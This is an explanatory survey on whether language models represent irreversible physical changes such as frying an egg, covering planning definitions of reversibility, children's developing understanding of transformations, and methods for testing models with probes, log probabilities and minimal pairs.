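# Testing whether language models represent irreversible physical state changes

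## Irreversible changes and what it takes to represent one

A fried egg cannot become raw again, but a melted ice cube can be refrozen. Most adults know this without having studied it, as part of their everyday knowledge of what actions do to objects, how long the results last and whether anything can undo them. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from text rather than from handling objects. Researchers in linguistics, AI planning and developmental psychology have built tests that bear on whether such models represent physical changes or only repeat what people write about them.

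A state is the set of properties an object has at a given moment, such as raw, whole, solid or hot. A state change is an event after which the object has different properties, or no longer exists as that object. A change is irreversible if no available action brings back the earlier state, so whether a change is irreversible depends on which actions count as available.

### Getting back to where you started

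The most precise definitions of irreversible change come from AI planning, which searches for sequences of actions that lead from a starting state to a goal. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) follows the usual practice of describing an action by its preconditions and its possible effects. Frying requires a raw egg and a hot pan, and its effect is a cooked egg. The action overwrites only the properties mentioned in its effect, so frying an egg does not change where it came from.

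A change from state s to state s′ is irreversible under a given set of actions if no sequence of those actions leads from s′ back to s.

Planning researchers also have a stricter notion of reversibility. *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (2021) uses STRIPS, a classic notation for planning problems, and calls an action "uniformly" reversible if the same sequence of actions undoes it whatever the state beforehand. Melting is uniformly reversible if every ice cube sits in a tray, because putting the tray in the freezer always undoes it. If a cube could also melt on the floor, no single sequence would work for every case, because that water would first have to be soaked up with a cloth.

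Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, turned the same idea into a number. They wanted AI agents to do their jobs without needless damage, for instance to cross a room without smashing a vase. They defined the reachability of state y from state x as

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N}\right]$$

where N is the number of steps the journey takes, π is the agent's way of choosing actions, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. With γ set to 1, R is the best achievable probability of ever arriving. After an irreversible change, the reachability of the old state is zero. With γ below 1, a long way back also lowers the score.

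Whether a change is irreversible depends on which actions are available, and people keep finding new ones. In 2015, chemists in California and Australia boiled egg whites for 20 minutes at 90 °C and then recovered a working protein from them, as Wilson reported for the University of California, Irvine. The team liquefied the whites with urea, then spun them in a machine whose shearing forces pulled the tangled proteins apart so that they could refold. They recovered only lysozyme, one of many proteins in egg white, and could not have made a raw egg from it. Because boiling an egg white is irreversible in a kitchen but partly reversible in a laboratory, a test question that doesn't specify the setting has no single right answer.

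Whether a change counts as reversible can also depend on the cost of undoing it. Canonaco and colleagues call an action reversible within a budget k if its effects can be undone for at most k. In their example of a shopping program, taking an item back out of the cart costs 1 unit. Once an order has shipped, getting back to the full cart costs at least 12, because the program must return the item, search for it again and add it again. Many household changes can likewise be undone in principle but are rarely worth undoing.

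Whether a change counts as irreversible also depends on what the description of the state includes. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that pushes a box to the right and later pushes it back. The box is where it was, but the agent now stands on the other side of it. Since the agent's position is part of the state, the push counts as irreversible. If the description left out the agent's position, the same push would count as reversible.

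Physicists use "irreversible" more strictly. The second law of thermodynamics is commonly stated in terms of entropy, which cannot decrease in a system that exchanges no heat with its surroundings. In *Bluff your way in the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, Uffink distinguishes several meanings of "irreversible" in that literature and calls Max Planck's "irrecoverability", meaning that no process fully restores the initial state. For Planck, this included restoring the surroundings along with the object. A freezer turns the puddle back into ice, but it draws power and warms the kitchen, so by Planck's standard the melting of the ice cube is as irreversible as the change to the egg. Uffink also separates three senses of "possible": allowed by a theory, available in nature and available to us. The everyday contrast between egg and ice uses the third sense and ignores effects on the surroundings.

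### Why the verb does not settle it

Melting and freezing rearrange a substance without turning it into another one, and both can generally be reversed. When an egg is cooked, heat breaks some of the bonds that hold the egg white's proteins in their folded forms, and the proteins then clump into a solid mass, as Scientific American explained in its account of the unboiling experiment. Cooling the egg does not separate them. Burning changes the material further, since paper combines with oxygen and turns into gas and ash. Cutting and breaking can leave the material unchanged. A smashed vase is chemically the same ceramic, but its pieces are no longer arranged as a vase.

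The same verb can describe a reversible change or an irreversible one. *2-PS1-4 Matter and Its Interactions*, a Next Generation Science Standard for American seven- and eight-year-olds, gives water and butter at different temperatures as examples of reversible change. Its examples of irreversible change are cooking an egg, heating paper and freezing a plant leaf. Freezing is therefore reversible for water but not for a leaf. Young (2020), in *Physical Science*, a teaching resource for the same standard, explains that water expands as it freezes and can rupture the solid structures that contain it. The torn tissue does not mend after the leaf thaws.

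(The egg, incidentally, is a stock classroom example. Young's notes state outright that it cannot be "uncooked". A language model has very probably met that sentence in many versions, so a correct answer about eggs is weak evidence of anything beyond a good memory.)

Melting can destroy an object irreversibly even though the phase change itself is reversible. If a melted snowman is put in a freezer, the water turns solid again, but as a slab of ice. More generally, Young points out that a phase change can leave a manufactured object permanently unfit for its purpose. Someone could build another snowman from fresh snow, but most people would call it a second snowman.

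Philosophers have long debated a similar puzzle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Material Constitution* discusses a version in which a sculptor shapes a lump of clay into a statue of David. If someone then squashes the statue, the lump survives but the statue does not. Some philosophers conclude that the lump and the statue were two objects in the same place all along, while others reject that as absurd. A test of language models does not need to settle this debate as long as its questions specify whether they are about the water or the snowman.

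Published labels do not always make clear whether a change is irreversible for the object or for its material. *Diagnosing Under-Development of Irreversible Processes in Video Generation* (2026) lists sixteen "irreversible processes", including melting candles and ice cream alongside rusting, rotting and burning. The label is reasonable in a study of how things look, since a collapsed candle does not regain its shape, but it would be wrong for the wax, which hardens as soon as it cools.

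### Five abilities

"Representing an irreversible change" therefore covers several things that a person or a program could have separately. It helps to split them.

| Ability | The fried egg | The melted snowman |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions: what must hold before the action | The egg is raw and the pan is hot | The air is above freezing |
| Result: what the action does | The white turns solid and opaque | The snow turns to water |
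| Persistence: carrying the result through later events | On a plate in the next room, the egg is still cooked | After lunch there is still a puddle |
| Reversibility: whether any available action leads back | Nothing in a kitchen makes it raw | A freezer restores ice, and nothing restores the snowman |
| Survival: what stays the same throughout | It is the same egg, now cooked | The water remains, in the same quantity, and the snowman is gone |

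Researchers call persistence "state tracking", which means working out the current state of objects from a starting state and the events since. Psychologists use "conservation" for the judgement that a quantity stays the same when only its appearance changes, which young children do not make at first.

The rows depend on one another. *Learning Multiple Object States from Actions via Large Language Models* (Tateno, Yagi and colleagues, 2024) points out that an egg can be cracked, whisked and raw at the same time. Heating a whisked egg gives a different result from heating one in its shell, so someone who loses track of the whisking will get the next result wrong even if they know exactly what heat does.

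There is some evidence that these abilities are separate in language models. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven openly available models on 1,040 problems set in small formal worlds and analysed their right and wrong answers with statistics borrowed from educational testing. Two separate abilities explained the pattern of answers better than one. The ability to tell whether an action is possible and what state follows from it improved with larger models and with step-by-step reasoning, but the ability to tell which states can be reached at all barely improved. Giving a 27-billion-parameter model a complete, verified list of reachable states raised its score on one reachability task from 56.9% to 70.0%.

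Irreversibility is by definition a question of reachability, so this result suggests that a model could accurately predict what frying does to an egg but misjudge whether the change is permanent. I would be cautious about this result, partly because the largest models in the study are far smaller than today's best. People also know that an egg stays fried without searching through every possible kitchen procedure, and a model may have stored that fact too. The search matters for unfamiliar cases, where there is no stored fact to use.

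No benchmark seems to test irreversibility alone. The evidence comes from tests designed for related purposes, and most of them cover only one or two rows of the table.

### What a language model learns, and how researchers look inside

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a text. Training compares those probabilities with the token that actually followed and adjusts the model's parameters to make that token more likely next time. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process for one family of models. The first stage, pretraining, ran over as many as 5.9 trillion tokens, and a further 100 billion tokens aimed at mathematics, code and general knowledge followed. The team then trained the resulting "base" model on example answers, on pairs of better and worse answers,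 and finally by reward on tasks such as mathematics and coding. Pretraining rewards accurate prediction of text about eggs, which may or may not be the same as rewarding accuracy about eggs themselves.

Researchers can use those probabilities to test a model without asking it questions. The log probability of a text is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to each token, given the tokens before it. A researcher can compare the log probability of "after ten minutes in the hot pan, the egg was solid" with that of the same sentence ending in "liquid" to see which version the model gives a higher probability. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, 2024) found that such comparisons tracked plausibility more reliably than direct questions did, both in base models and in models trained to follow instructions. However, words that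 often appear together also raise the score, whether or not the model represents the egg's state.

Another method examines the model's internal states. A model passes a prompt through several dozen layers, and each layer computes an internal state, which is a list of numbers, for every token, drawing on the tokens before it. Laubrock (2026) explains this process for readers from psychology in *Represented but misread*. Researchers train a linear probe, a simple classifier, on these states, for example to separate stories in which the egg is already cooked from stories in which it is still raw. If the probe succeeds on new stories, the states contain that information in an easily readable form.

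A model can have that information without using it in its answers. Laubrock probed models for the truth of statements with and without "not" in them. The probes performed at or near their ceiling in every model, but several base models didn't use the information the probes could read when they answered. Later training fixed this. Huang and colleagues found a similar gap on questions about the state that follows an action. Their probes classified 88% of candidate answers correctly, and in 45% of cases the probe was right while the model's own judgment was wrong. A model that gives a wrong answer about an egg may therefore still have the right information.

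The most ambitious claim about a language model is that it has a world model, an internal representation of a situation and its rules of change that it can use to predict what follows. The idea goes back to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who wrote in 1943 of an organism carrying a "small-scale model" of reality in its head and trying out alternatives on it. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* contrasts this with another possibility, "bags of heuristics", which are many separate rules of thumb that need not agree with one another. Its example is a model that gave nearly perfect directions around Manhattan until researchers blocked 1% of the streets and its performance collapsed. A consistent map would have allowed a detour. A comparable test in the kitchen would use an unfamiliar object or an unusual order of events, where familiar sentences about eggs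 don't help.

### Stating a fact and using it

A model can answer "no" to "can you unfry an egg?" and still go wrong when that fact matters but nobody mentions it. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) partly tests this. Its questions describe a physical situation and a tool, and ask whether using the tool would be wise. A humidifier helps a dry room but harms a wet one, so the model has to consider the state of the room as well as what humidifiers do. Of the 1,880 questions in the main set, 1,256 belong to groups in which the same tool appears in different situations with opposite answers.

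Even in that case, a question indicates which tool to use. Suppose instead that a model is continuing a story in which Anna fries the last egg in the house and then decides to make mayonnaise, which needs a raw one. In a sensible continuation, she goes to the shop or changes her mind, although the prompt never mentions reversibility.

Ordinary text often omits the state of an object. Tateno and colleagues note that people who narrate instructional videos mostly describe their actions and rarely mention the object's state, because viewers can see it. A model that reads "crack the eggs and whisk them" in a transcript has to infer that the eggs are still raw.

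## What children understand about physical transformations, and when

A child who watches someone crack and whisk eggs can see that they are still raw, which the transcript leaves out. Children also spend years dropping, pouring, biting and breaking things themselves. Psychologists have studied most of the five abilities in the table, and the ages they report range from about eight months to about ten years. Some of that range reflects real differences between the abilities, and the rest comes from whether the test requires the child to look, point, answer a question or draw a picture.

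### What can break a box

Infants cannot answer questions, so psychologists time how long they look at things. In one common procedure, an infant watches the same event repeatedly until interest fades, which psychologists call habituation. The researchers then show a new event, and longer looking suggests that it did not fit what the infant had come to expect.

Muentener and Carey (2010), in *Infants' Causal Representations of State Change Events*, used this procedure to find out what eight-month-olds think can break an object. Infants saw something move behind a screen towards a partly hidden box, and then the box changed, but they could not see whether the two had touched. After habituation, the researchers removed the screen and showed the whole event in two versions. The moving thing reached the box in the "contact" version and stopped two inches short in the "gap" version, but the box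 changed in the same way in both. Infants who had assumed that a touch caused the change should look longer at the gap version.

| Infants | What approached the box | What the box did in the test | Looking time, gap | Looking time, contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Toy train | Slid away | 6.0 s | 4.5 s |
| 40 | Toy train | Broke, or changed colour and played music | 6.9 s | 7.5 s (no reliable difference) |
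| 40 | Human hand | Broke, or changed colour and played music | 7.9 s | 6.1 s |
| 20 | Human hand | Stayed whole, after breaking during habituation | 5.9 s | 7.9 s |
| 20 | Hopping object with a face | Broke | 9.8 s | 6.1 s |

The infants treated the train as able to push a box but not to break one. They accepted a hand as the cause of breaking, and also an object made of two fabric-covered Styrofoam balls with a face, about the size of the train and in the same colours, once they had watched it hop around the stage by itself. The experiment with the unbroken box rules out the simpler explanation that babies expect a hand to touch whatever it reaches for, because they looked longer when the hand touched the box and nothing happened.

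During habituation, the box changed whenever the train or the hand went behind the screen. The infants therefore had the same evidence in both cases that the two events went together, but they drew different conclusions. Muentener and Carey argue that infants must bring some assumptions about which kinds of things can cause which kinds of change. They take no position on whether those assumptions are innate, and infants could have learned a good deal about hands by eight months.

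The infants' prior experience differed between the experiments. They had presumably seen objects push other objects since birth, but the breaking box was new to them. Infants in the breaking condition first played with a solid copy of the box, so that they would think the box on the stage was one piece.

The experiments are relevant to the "preconditions" row of the table because they concern what has to be present for a change to happen. They don't test whether infants understand that some changes are permanent. Infants looked at the breaking box and the colour-changing box in much the same way, although a colour can change back. The box that had fallen into five pieces was whole again at the start of the next trial, up to twelve times in a row, and nobody measured whether the infants found that strange.

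An experiment with toddlers suggests the same interest in who or what causes a change. In *Mind the Gap*, a block slid towards the base of a toy aeroplane, and the aeroplane started up. Some toddlers saw the block begin to move by itself. Others saw it come out from behind a barrier already moving, as if someone had pushed it. Only the second group looked longest when the block stopped short and the toy started anyway, or when the block arrived and the toy did nothing.

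### Cups, hammers and wizards

By the age of three, children know what many everyday tools do to objects. Gelman and Baillargeon (1983), in *A Review of Some Piagetian Concepts*, describe a picture task that Gelman ran with Bullock and Meck in 1980, based on one that chimpanzees had passed. Each three-picture sequence showed an object, an instrument and the object afterwards, such as a cup, a hammer and a broken cup. The experimenters left one picture out, and children aged three and four chose the missing one from three cards. Half the sequences showed familiar events, such as cutting fruit, and half showed odd ones, such as sewing the two halves of a banana together. Both age groups scored nearly perfectly.

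The odd sequences are more informative because a three-year-old has probably watched many adults cut fruit but has not seen anyone sew a banana, so the child has to reason from both what needles do and what has happened to the banana.

In a further experiment the missing picture was always the instrument, and the children worked through the same two states in both directions, from a whole apple to a cut one and from a cut apple to a whole one. They did very well both ways. Gelman and Baillargeon take this as evidence against the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget's view that children of this age have serious trouble relating an object's states to the change between them. It is weaker evidence about whether children understand irreversibility, because the pictures already show the apple whole again and the child only has to choose the tool responsible. A child could choose the right card and still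 believe, as most adults do, that a mended apple is not what it was before.

Goswami and Brown (1990) built analogies from familiar changes such as melting and cutting. For example, a child might see chocolate paired with melted chocolate, then have to choose the picture that goes with a snowman in the same way. The child has to work out what happened in the first pair and apply it to a new object. Preschoolers usually do badly at analogies, but they did better when a familiar physical process linked the pictures. Critics replied that none of the wrong answers looked similar enough to tempt a child who was matching pictures by appearance. A child who knows that snowmen melt could also pick the melted snowman without looking at the chocolate.

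Goddu, Lombrozo and Gopnik (2020), in *Transformations and transfer*, ruled out that shortcut by using changes that no child could know in advance. They ran four experiments with 168 three- and four-year-olds. In the first, 24 children heard about wizards. One wizard, Gwen, turned an apple into a bigger apple and a dog into a bigger dog. Each child chose between two cards to show what Gwen would do next. One card showed a new object growing, and the other showed an object that looked like the earlier ones but changed in some other way. Another 24 children saw the same cards without any wizard and said which card went best with the others.

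Over six such stories, the children who heard about wizards chose the matching change 3.96 times on average, and the others chose it 1.13 times, where guessing would give 3. So without a story about causes, children strongly preferred the card that looked similar, and with one they attended to what had happened to the object. The three-year-olds who heard the stories scored 3.33, no better than guessing but far above the three-year-olds who heard none. The above-chance score in this experiment therefore came from the four-year-olds. Later experiments in the series used animations, checked that children weren't just choosing the newest object, and tested whether movement on the screen would help without any mention of a cause. Goddu and colleagues conclude from the whole series that the causal story made the difference.

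The children had only two examples before each choice, so this is fairly strong evidence that four-year-olds can learn a kind of change and apply it to another object. The changes were magical, though, and some came in opposite pairs, such as growing and shrinking. Nothing in the stories suggested that one direction was harder than the other.

Most English-speaking children also know the words "break", "drop", "dry" and "open" between the ages of two and two and a half, according to Rose, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cause and burn in development*. The researchers tested 690 children on finer distinctions, such as the one between "caused" and "broke". In one story, Andy hits Suzy with his bike, Suzy falls into a fence, and the fence breaks. Children as young as four said that Andy "caused" the fence to break but that Suzy "broke" it, so by that age they connect "broke" with whoever touched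 the object.

Some changes happen because someone failed to act, as when ice cream melts because nobody put it back in the freezer. Rose and colleagues tested children's understanding of such cases with a story in which Suzy leaves her sunscreen at home and gets sunburnt. Only older children said that the missing sunscreen "caused" the burn, but when asked why she got burnt, even four-year-olds mentioned the sunscreen. The younger children understood the event but did not yet apply the word "cause" to the missing sunscreen.

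### Keeping track through several steps

Psychologists have more evidence about children's memory for the order of events than about whether children track an object's state. *Developmental Perspectives on the Psychology of Time* (Friedman, 2008) reviews experiments in which infants watched an adult perform a short series of actions, such as setting up a stand, hanging a piece of metal from it and striking the metal. Thirteen-month-olds who saw a series twice still showed some memory of the order eight months later. Many four-year-olds can also explain that to make cookies, people put chocolate chips in the dough, put the cookies in the oven, take them out and then eat them.

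This is good evidence that children learn the order of a routine. But a child can recite that baking comes before eating without keeping track of whether this particular batch has been baked. To test whether children keep track of a lasting change, an experimenter would have to change an object, let several unrelated things happen, and then ask what the object is like now. Language models face roughly the same task when they process recipes.

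### Running the film backwards

A film of a cookie breaking looks wrong in reverse because the pieces fly together. In *Arrows of Time in Infancy*, Friedman (2002) tested whether infants know which way such changes go by showing forward and backward videos to four- and eight-month-olds in seven experiments. The four-month-olds preferred the forward version of liquid pouring from a beaker into a glass. The eight-month-olds looked longer at the forward versions of this and four other events involving gravity, but showed no preference when an object came apart into pieces.

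This result is striking next to the box experiments because, at eight months, infants connect a hand with an object's breaking but give no sign of knowing that breaking goes only one way. The absence of a preference is weak evidence, however, since an infant may notice a difference and find both films equally interesting. Looking time is also hard to interpret, since Friedman's infants looked longer at the normal event while Muentener and Carey's looked longer at the odd one. Researchers have to work out what longer looking means in each design. Friedman ran several of the experiments to check that the infants were not simply attracted to some visual feature of the forward films.

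Friedman concludes in the later review that children become sensitive to the direction of breaking at some unknown point between twelve months and three and a half years. The upper limit comes from *Arrows of Time in Early Childhood* (Friedman, 2003), which reports three studies with 149 children aged three and a half to six and a half. Some children compared forward and backward videos of events such as dropping blocks or breaking a cookie. Others judged what would happen if somebody attempted the action. Even the youngest, up to four and a half, recognised that the backward versions were wrong, and relatively few children predicted an impossible change.

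This is the closest result in the research on children to the fried egg example. By three and a half, most children have broken many cookies themselves. Young children also know about one-way changes that are too slow to watch. Friedman notes that they say animals grow larger over time but not smaller.

Showing children a backward film tests something slightly different from whether they understand reversibility. Reversed footage of an ice cube melting on a table looks just as absurd as reversed footage of an egg frying, because a puddle doesn't turn back into a cube on its own, even though someone could refreeze the water. A child who rejects both films knows what happens when nobody intervenes, but may not know that only one of the two changes can be undone. The same limit applies to tests that show reversed video to AI models. The obvious experiment would be to ask young children to sort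 melted ice, fried eggs, broken cookies and folded paper by whether someone could change them back.

### The dispute over disorder

Wind can scatter paper plates across a lawn, but it does not set them out on a table. Physicists describe this asymmetry with entropy, which roughly measures disorder. Psychologists have disagreed by several years about when children understand the asymmetry.

The American Scholar's *On Expecting Things to Fall Apart* describes the experiment behind the later date. In 1981 Thomas Shultz and Marilyn Coddington asked children to draw what a box of marbles, sorted by colour, would look like after somebody shook it. Nine-year-olds drew the marbles getting more mixed with each shake. Six-year-olds did not, and they did not look especially puzzled when the marbles stayed in place. Shultz and Coddington concluded that children develop this understanding between six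 and nine. Other early studies had similar results, with younger children often predicting that a disturbed set of objects would return to its original order.

*The Development of an Intuitive Understanding of Entropy* (Friedman, 2001) tested 306 children aged three to eleven. In one experiment, children saw "before" and "after" pictures of a picnic table, one neat and one strewn with plates and cutlery. The experimenter told them somebody had said the wind did it, and asked, "Do you think the wind can make this happen?" Four-year-olds were more likely to accept that the wind had made a mess than that it had tidied one up. Older children made this distinction more consistently and could use it to explain their answers.

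A question like that invites a "yes", and small children often agree with adults. But a child who says "yes" to everything will say it equally often about the mess and the tidying, so the difference between the two is still evidence.

The age at which children showed this understanding also changed when Friedman changed the task. *Intuitive understanding of entropy in 3-5 year olds* (2002), a conference poster, reports a repeat of Friedman's third experiment with pictures instead of televised events. Children had to choose how things would end up. In both versions, a clear majority of five-year-olds predicted that an orderly set would become disorderly. Most four-year-olds predicted it too, but the majority was too small to be statistically reliable, and three-year-olds split about evenly.

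The poster also reports children's predictions for a set that was already a mess, which bear more closely on irreversibility. None of Friedman's age groups in that experiment reliably predicted that it would still be a mess afterwards, but the five-year-olds in the repeat did. Children seem to learn that wind will scatter a neat picnic a little before they learn that it will not put a scattered one back in order.

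Other researchers found signs of the same understanding in infants. Lili Ma and Fei Xu showed nine-month-olds a group of red and yellow balls, arranged either at random or in a regular pattern, and then revealed either a human hand or a mechanical claw as the cause. The infants looked longer at the claw than at the hand, but only when the balls were in a regular pattern, The American Scholar reports. The claw no longer surprised infants who had earlier seen a person operating it. *Early understandings of the link between agents and order* reports a related expectation in twelve-month-olds, who associate living agents with making order and inanimate objects with making disorder.

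| What the child had to do | Youngest group to succeed |
|---|---|
| Draw sorted marbles after someone shakes the box | Nine-year-olds |
| Choose how a neat set of objects will end up | Five-year-olds |
| Say whether the wind could have made a given change | Four-year-olds |
| Look at a hand or a claw beside a regular pattern | Nine-month-olds |

Drawing demands the most of a child, who has to imagine a particular jumble, remember it and draw it. A neat row of marbles is also easier to draw. Choosing a picture removes the drawing but still requires the child to predict something that hasn't happened. In work on how children think about time, Maheshwari and Barner (2026) point out that the ability to reason about events they have not witnessed develops gradually through early and middle childhood. A yes-or-no question supplies both the event and its outcome, so the child only has to judge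 whether the two fit.

In *Predicting the outcomes of physical events*, Hood, Carey and Prasada (2000) gave two-year-olds search tasks that depended on knowing that solid objects block and support one another. The two-year-olds did poorly, although much younger infants appear to know these things when researchers measure their looking. This makes it hard to treat the youngest age at which children seem to understand an event as the true one and blame later failures on clumsy tests. Either searching requires planning that two-year-olds can't yet manage, or the knowledge infants show by looking is too weak to guide action. Rose and colleagues describe a similar case. Two-year-olds watched a block touch a base, which lit up a toy aeroplane at the far end of a long wire. When an adult asked them to make the toy go, they did not use the block.

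The psychologists also measured different things. Noticing that a claw is unlikely to make patterns takes less understanding than knowing that repeated shaking will mix marbles further each time. Adults know both, but children need not learn them at the same time.

A scattered picnic is also easier to undo than a broken cookie, because a person can lay the table again in a few minutes. Under the definition used in planning research, the scattering is irreversible if only the wind can act on the picnic and reversible if a person is available. The infants who accepted a neat pattern from a hand but not from a claw may have had the beginnings of this distinction.

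### The same amount of water

Young children's best-known mistakes about physical transformations concern what stays the same. Piaget's conservation tasks begin with two equal things, such as two rows of counters or two identical glasses of water. While the child watches, the experimenter spreads out one row, or pours one glass into a container of another shape, then asks whether the two are still equal. Preschoolers typically say that the longer row has more counters. Gelman (1978), in *Cognitive Development*, explains that Piaget concluded from this that young children lack a concept of number. Piaget reported that children do not conserve number before age six or seven, mass before eight, or weight before ten.

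Piaget explained this by the reversibility of thought, not of physical changes. In his account, an older child can mentally reverse the pouring and see that the water would fill the first glass again. A younger child cannot do this and so judges by how the water looks. If Piaget was right, children acquire these kinds of understanding in an odd order. A child of three and a half knows that a broken cookie will not reassemble, but several years later the same child still gives the wrong answer about pouring, which anyone can undo by tipping the water back.

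Psychologists have repeated Piaget's results many times, and Gelman and Baillargeon accept them but question what the children's failures mean. Ellen Markman gave four- and five-year-olds two versions of the counter task that differed only in the nouns. Some children heard about trees, soldiers or birds, and others heard about a forest, an army or a flock. Those who heard the ordinary plurals did poorly, while those who heard the collective nouns averaged 3.2 correct answers out of 4 and could explain them. Both groups saw identical displays, so the appearance of the longer row cannot by itself explain the failures. A word such as "army" may direct children's attention to the whole group, which does not grow when the soldiers spread out.

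Another objection is that in Piaget's procedure the experimenter asks the same question before and after the change, and a child may reasonably suppose that an adult who asks again wants a different answer. Samuel and Bryant (1984) dropped the opening question and found that children made fewer mistakes. In *Conservation experiments*, a column for psychology students, Gross presents their work as a challenge to the earlier findings but still places conservation at about age seven. The changes in wording show that Piaget's standard task underestimates children, but they don't remove the difference between three-year-olds and eight-year-olds.

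Appearances do affect children's judgements to some extent. In a 1966 study by Jerome Bruner and colleagues, the experimenter poured water into a differently shaped beaker behind a screen that hid the new water level. Children were then less likely to abandon their earlier judgement that the amounts were equal. One explanation for the effect of appearances was that preschoolers attend to a single dimension, such as height, and ignore width. Anderson and Cuneo tested this in 1978 by asking children to rate how happy another child would be to get rectangular cookies of various sizes. Five-year-olds took both height and width into account, and Cuneo later found the same in three- and four-year-olds. Their ratings fitted a rule of adding height to width, rather than multiplying them to get the area.

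Piaget's prediction that a child who conserves must understand compensation also failed. Compensation means that the higher water level in a narrower glass makes up for the smaller width. In one study, 11 of 15 children conserved, but only 6 passed when the researcher also required them to show compensation. Gelman and Baillargeon discuss an alternative in which children start from the simpler fact that nobody added or removed any water. On this view, a child can know that the amount is the same without understanding compensation.

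In simpler cases, preschoolers can also distinguish what an object looks like from what it is. Flavell, Flavell and Green put white paper behind pink plastic, and more than half of the three-year-olds could say that the paper looked pink but was really white. However, only the paper's appearance changes here, and the child can remove the plastic to check.

### Salt that seems to vanish

Children have more trouble when they can no longer see the material. In *To What Extent Is General Intelligence Relevant to Causal Reasoning?*, Dündar-Coecke (2022) interviewed 138 pupils aged five to eleven at two primary schools in Oxford. Each child predicted, watched and then explained three processes: a stone and a grape sinking through a tall jar of water, water climbing through strips of tissue and blotting paper, and table salt and rock salt dissolving in warm water. The table salt dissolved faster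 because its smaller grains have more surface area relative to their volume.

The children consistently found dissolving the hardest to explain. They could hold the stone and the grape before dropping them, and both were still there at the bottom of the jar, but the salt disappeared as they watched. Seeing salt dissolve was evidently not enough for them to explain it, since every child had just seen it happen and had probably seen sugar or salt dissolve at home.

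Dündar-Coecke also gave the children three intelligence tests, two verbal and one in which they copied patterns with coloured blocks. Scores on the block test helped predict how well the children explained the processes, even after controlling for general ability. This is consistent with the task, which requires children to work out a mechanism too small to see. It suggests that children struggle with the reasoning as well as with missing facts or vocabulary.

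The interviews asked children to explain dissolving, and a child who cannot say why fine salt dissolves faster may still believe that the salt is in the water. A child who believes the salt no longer exists has made a more basic mistake, which affects reversibility as well as conservation. Letting the water evaporate leaves the salt behind, so that child has mistaken a reversible change for a permanent one.

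## Designing a test that word association cannot pass

No child could have known in advance what the wizard Gwen would do to an apple, but researchers who test language models can rarely be sure that the answer wasn't in the training text. A model that answers "no" to "can you uncook an egg?" may only be repeating a stock classroom sentence. Researchers call it contamination when the training text includes the test question, or something close enough to give away the answer.

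Test questions about physical changes are especially prone to contamination because schools teach the subject. *Autoregressive Reasoning over Chains of Facts with Transformers* (2020) reproduces a science question about an ice cube on a plat​e that changes to water. The answer, "melting", is listed with supporting facts, such as that an ice cube is a kind of solid. A model's public training text may therefore contain the question, the answer and the reasoning together.

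*LastingBench* (2025) tested for memorised answers by rewriting benchmark questions to contradict the originals. The accompanying text stayed the same, and models could answer "I don't know". On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku still gave the original answer to 40% of the rewritten questions. Some of those errors may come from careless reading, since the accompanying text still supported the old answer.

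A similar test for eggs could use a story in which Ben leaves a raw egg in a cold pan for an hour and then wants to make mayonnaise. The egg is still raw, so he can use it. A model that relies only on the association between eggs, pans and permanent change will predict that he buys another.

### Changing one word

Minimal pairs are linguists' standard way of controlling for familiar wording. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) defines a minimal pair as two sentences that differ in exactly one element, where one breaks a rule. A model gets credit for knowing the rule if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. The best-known English set, BLiMP, has 67 types of grammatical contrast with 1,000 pairs each, according to *BLiMP-RO* (2026), which describes a Romanian counterpart.

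Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2023), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, used the method on events instead of grammar. They made most of their pairs by swapping the doer of an action with the person or thing it was done to, so both sentences contained the same words. They tested five models, from BERT (2018) to the 30-billion-parameter MPT (2023).

| Example pair | Number of pairs | The wrong version is | People | Five models |
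|---|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher bought the laptop / The laptop bought the teacher | 128 | Mostly impossible | 100% | 93–98% |
| The actor won the award / the battle | 395 | Unlikely | 99% | 86–93% |
| The cop is arresting the criminal / The criminal is arresting the cop | 38 | Unlikely | 100% | 79–89% |
| The nanny tutored the boy / The boy tutored the nanny | 129 | Unlikely | 95% | 74–84% |

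The models almost always ranked possible events above impossible ones, but they less reliably ranked likely events above unlikely ones. People got all the pairs about arrests right, which suggests that the gap does not simply reflect harder questions.

The same study shows why researchers compare sentences within a pair instead of looking at each sentence's probability alone. Across the pairs with swapped roles, a model's scores for the sensible and reversed sentences had a correlation of between 0.57 and 0.95. The scores depended heavily on which words a sentence contained. Kauf and colleagues also reworded sentences, for example changing "the teacher bought the laptop" to "the instructor purchased the computer". The correlation between scores for the original and reworded sentences was 0.90 for people's ratings, but between 0.27 and 0.56 for the models.

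The impossible sentences also paired verbs with the wrong kinds of nouns. A laptop cannot buy anything because it is not alive, and a model can reject a sentence in which one does just by learning which kinds of nouns go with "bought". "The fried egg became raw again" contains no such mismatch between noun and verb.

Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, pointed out another weakness in earlier tests of this kind. The possible event was usually also the typical one, so a model could succeed by choosing whatever sounded familiar. They built sentence pairs in which word association favoured the wrong answer. For example, a car can get a parking ticket from an explorer, though that would be odd, but not from a brake, even though "brake" is more closely associated with "car".

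Llama-3.1-8B chose the possible event in 31% of these pairs and Gemma-2-9b in 17%, where guessing would give 50%. When the possible event was typical, the same Llama model scored at least 98%. No Pythia model, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, scored above chance on these pairs at any point in training. Michaelov and colleagues tested only base models and used only sentences in which something lifeless acts like a person, so the result does not establish that models fail on physical changes, but it does show that a model can score very high on a test until word association favors the wrong answer.

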